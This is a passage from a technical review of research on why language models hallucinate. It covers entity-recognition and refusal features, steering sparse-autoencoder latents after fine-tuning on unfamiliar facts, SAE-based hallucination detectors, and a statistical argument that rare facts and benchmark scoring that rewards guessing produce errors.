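*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an informal study posted on a forum, reports a case in which the model recognises a name but gets the fact wrong. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its entity features still works on this wrong answer. The study used transcoders and found shared entity features in layers 4 to 10, consistent with the layer 9 peak that Ferrando and colleagues found with SAEs.

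The mechanisms in Gemma and Claude may differ. In Gemma, removing the unknown-entity direction had a large effect on refusals and raising the known-entity latent had a small one, but in Claude the known-entity features suppress refusals. The account of Claude also omits influence that passes through error nodes, which could include other causes of a refusal or a false answer.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

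Training can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already has. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, fine-tuned three models on short factual questions. For each model they made seven training sets of equal size, with the share of facts new to the model ranging from 0% to 100%. The more unknown facts the set contained, the worse the model did on other questions, especially after long training. Dimakopoulos and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, which is reasonable because the models weren't trained to decline to answer.

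They then looked for latents in the middle layer whose average activation rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts grew. To exclude chance patterns, they resampled the questions 1,000 times and kept a latent only if it was among the most changed every time. Between 160 and 713 latents passed for each direction of change. Finally, they took the models trained only on unknown facts and pushed the residual stream along one latent's direction at a time, forwards or backwards, to see whether accuracy recovered:

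| Model | Accuracy after training on known facts | Accuracy after training on unknown facts | The latter with the best single latent steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% |

The gains amount to 39% of the gap between the first two columns for Llama, 21% for Gemma and 38% for Mistral. Dimakopoulos and colleagues chose the latents and steering strengths using the same questions on which they measured these gains, but steering worked almost as well on new questions. Steering with control latents, which showed no trend, mostly lowered accuracy.

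Depending on the latent, the model trained on known facts also correctly answered 72% to 87% of the questions whose answers steering corrected. This suggests that the knowledge was still in the model but had become harder to retrieve. If so, these errors have an identifiable cause well before the output.

Part of the gain may also come from correct guesses of common countries. Many of the corrected answers are about countries and capitals, and for one Llama latent more than half concern a country of origin. That latent and another of the most effective ones in Llama are active on place names. Pushing a model towards or away from place names could change how often it guesses a common country, and some of those guesses would be right. The overlap with the model trained on known facts doesn't rule this out, because that model would probably get many of the same easy questions right.

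The best steering strengths also pushed the latents far past their levels in the better model, so steering didn't simply undo what fine-tuning had changed. Dimakopoulos and colleagues therefore say that the directions influence recall but have not been shown to be the mechanism of forgetting. They intervened only at the middle layer, so they didn't test whether a change near the output would have worked as well.

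### Errors in summaries

A mechanism for unknown names may not explain false summaries, because a model can write one even when the article contains every fact it needs. Suresh and colleagues could partly predict how unfaithful Gemma 2B's summaries would be from the latents active on the article at layer 11, but not from those at layer 18. They also used the layer 11 latents for the simpler task of predicting whether a summary would score above or below the median for hallucination, and were right 73% of the time.

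The same method did less well on short questions, even though it could again use latents from the prompt. On TriviaQA, its AUC was 70.8% with latents from layer 11 and 59.1% with those from layer 17. A method that measures the similarity between several answers to the same question scored 68.9%. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, layer 11 reached 53.9%, compared with 66.4% for the similarity method. What these latents detect in articles is therefore not a general sign of a coming error.

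Suresh and colleagues suggest that when a model's input is unclear, it activates familiar concepts that the input doesn't justify. Some of their evidence comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They trained SAEs on its activations for 1.3 million images of random noise, then searched 50,000 photographs for those that activated each latent most. For many latents, these photographs shared a clear subject, such as sharks, cat faces or jack-o'-lanterns, although the SAEs had never been trained on photographs. Pushing CLIP's activations along some of these latents made CLIP assign the latent's subject to all 32 unrelated images in a test batch.

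This result could arise even if CLIP doesn't find sharks in noise. CLIP processes noise and photographs with the same weights, so the activations for both may vary along many of the same directions. An SAE trained on noise could learn such a direction, and a search through photographs would then find a subject that activates it. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries can get good interpretability scores, which is another reason for caution.

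The language experiment, in which Suresh and colleagues shuffled the words of a text, has more bearing on the final layers. These are the average numbers of active latents in three of the twelve layers of Pythia-160M:

| Layer | Normal text | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 67.6 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 14.9 |

The increase of about 81 latents at layer 9 shrinks to about 4 by the last layer. Each layer has its own SAE, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller increase weakens the case that shuffled text causes much more interference at the output. In the earlier estimate, 4 extra features would leave the noise at about 0.15 of the signal instead of raising it to 0.24.

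Suresh and colleagues provide some causal evidence for the middle layer. After they deleted ten latents at layer 11, one summary about care homes in Wales no longer contained an invented completion date or an unsupported claim that a review was the first of its kind. Showing that these ten latents were responsible would also require deleting ten random latents that are active on the same articles and comparing the results.

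### A detector built on later layers

*HalluSAE* makes a case for layers closer to the output. It analyses Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, and begins by calculating what it calls the energy of an answer at each layer:

E = ‖f − μ‖²

where f is the vector of latent activations and μ is its average over factual answers. The average energy of hallucinated answers was about the same as that of factual ones up to layer 22. The gap then grew about 21-fold between layers 23 and 35 and stayed high afterwards. The paper interprets this as a phase transition, in which the model abruptly moves from a stable factual state to an unstable one.

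There is a less dramatic interpretation. Because the formula measures distance from the average factual answer, the gap in average energy equals

‖μ_h − μ‖² + (V_h − V_f)

where μ_h is the average for hallucinated answers and V_h and V_f are the total variances of the two groups. The first term is positive whenever the two groups differ on average, whether in accuracy, topic or wording. Both terms also grow with the size of the activations, which usually increases with depth. A growing gap can therefore show where the two groups of answers differ most, but not that an error begins there.

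The next step is to calculate how much each latent in layers 23 to 35 directly favours the wrong token over the correct one. The experiment proposed in the previous section would measure the same quantity at the last layer. For layers 23 to 35 it is only an approximation, because the 6 to 18 layers that follow can still change the latent's effect. The method keeps the 100 latents with the largest average values and trains a linear classifier on their activations.

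The classifier reached an AUC of 92.9% on questions from HaluEval, the dataset that also supplied its training examples, and 80.4% on TriviaQA. The best of eight other detectors scored 84.4% and 78.9%, so the advantage on unfamiliar data was 1.5 points. Choosing 100 latents from different groups of layers gave these results:

| Layers | AUC on HaluEval | AUC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 81% | 73% |
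| 23 to 35 | 93% | 80% |
| 29 to 41 | 88% | 78% |

Even the first thirteen layers predict hallucinations fairly well, which suggests that part of the signal comes from the type of question. This would fit Nourbakhsh and colleagues' finding that nearly all the latents chosen by their version of the method failed a check for format and topic. Random latents from layers 23 to 35 also had an AUC of 76% on HaluEval. On TriviaQA, the paper gives 68% for random latents in one place and 62% in another, and gives 80% for its own method in the main text but 84% in an appendix. The size of the method's advantage over random latents is therefore uncertain.

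One of the chosen latents, in layer 27, is most active on wrong answers that give the year 1993. Another, in layer 23, is most active when the model confuses Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. *HalluSAE* describes its detection as causal, but it never deletes or steers a latent to see whether the answer changes. The latent for 1993 might produce the wrong year, or it might represent a year already determined in earlier layers.

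The paper also reports that the top 0.1% of latents account for 41% of the total attribution, and concludes that a few features drive hallucinations. But this total includes only latents, so a few of them could account for much of it even if most of a false answer's lead came from the reconstruction error.

Any search through a dictionary can find only causes that the dictionary contains. Ferrando et al. and Dimakopoulos et al. at least showed by intervention that the directions they found affect the output. Their results don't rule out further causes in the reconstruction error, and neither study was designed to measure how much of the false answers' lead comes from that error.

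### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

Some hallucinations can be predicted without looking inside the model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that fitting any model to text leads to certain errors, even if every statement in the text is true. They extend a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which showed that a model that predicts text well can be expected to state falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

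The main example is birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, so a model has either learned the date or has to guess. The key quantity is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Alan Turing devised a method that uses this share to estimate how likely the next fact of the same kind is to be missing from the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, about 20% of further ones will be new to the model. A model that imitates its training text will often state a date for these too, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

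Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays m is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18%, less δ. With only a million examples the third term grows to 0.12, and the minimum is about 8%.

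The calibration term δ measures the gap between the total probability that the model gives to its likely answers and the total that the training text gives to those same answers. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because rescaling the model's probabilities to close a gap would lower the loss. A badly calibrated model can avoid the bound. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it predicts text very poorly. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable for a finished product, which could answer from a fixed database and decline all other questions.

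This argument doesn't depend on how the model computes its answers, so it would apply equally to a transformer whose features never overlap and whose activations an SAE reconstructs perfectly. Better interpretability could show that the model was guessing, but it wouldn't supply the missing birthday.

The bound is only a minimum, so other causes can raise the error rate above it. Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated method can keep the error rate close to the singleton rate when there is plenty of data. If the singleton rate for birthdays were 20% and a calibrated model got 35% of them wrong, about 15 percentage points would be due to the model rather than the rarity of the facts. Some of that excess could come from interference or from the kind of poor recall that Dimakopoulos and colleagues studied.

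Kalai and colleagues call such cases poor models. One of their examples is a model that predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should continue with "his mind", but the model makes the same prediction for both because it uses only the words "out of". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

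A more recent example is counting letters. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues partly attribute the difficulty to the model receiving tokens rather than individual letters. The mistake doesn't come from a missing fact or an unfamiliar name, so neither the singleton rate nor known-entity latents explain it.

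Developers try to reduce hallucinations after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks hinder this by rewarding guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

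They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to lose 1 point by answering, while one that is 95% sure can expect to gain 0.5.

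This explanation is compatible with a default refusal. Training could determine how strong the refusal is, while known-entity features determine when it is suppressed. In the earlier calculation, refusing started 4 logits ahead and the model answered questions about a half-familiar name 73% of the time. If training that rewards guessing cut that lead to 2 logits, the model would answer 95% of the time with no added knowledge. One could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the usual scoring and one with penalties, and comparing the strength of their refusal features.

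The statistical account predicts how often a model will be wrong about rare facts, but not which wrong answer it will give. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. When a model has almost no information about the answer, the logits of the candidates are probably close together, so small influences can change which one it gives. These include random sampling and could also include interference from unrelated features.
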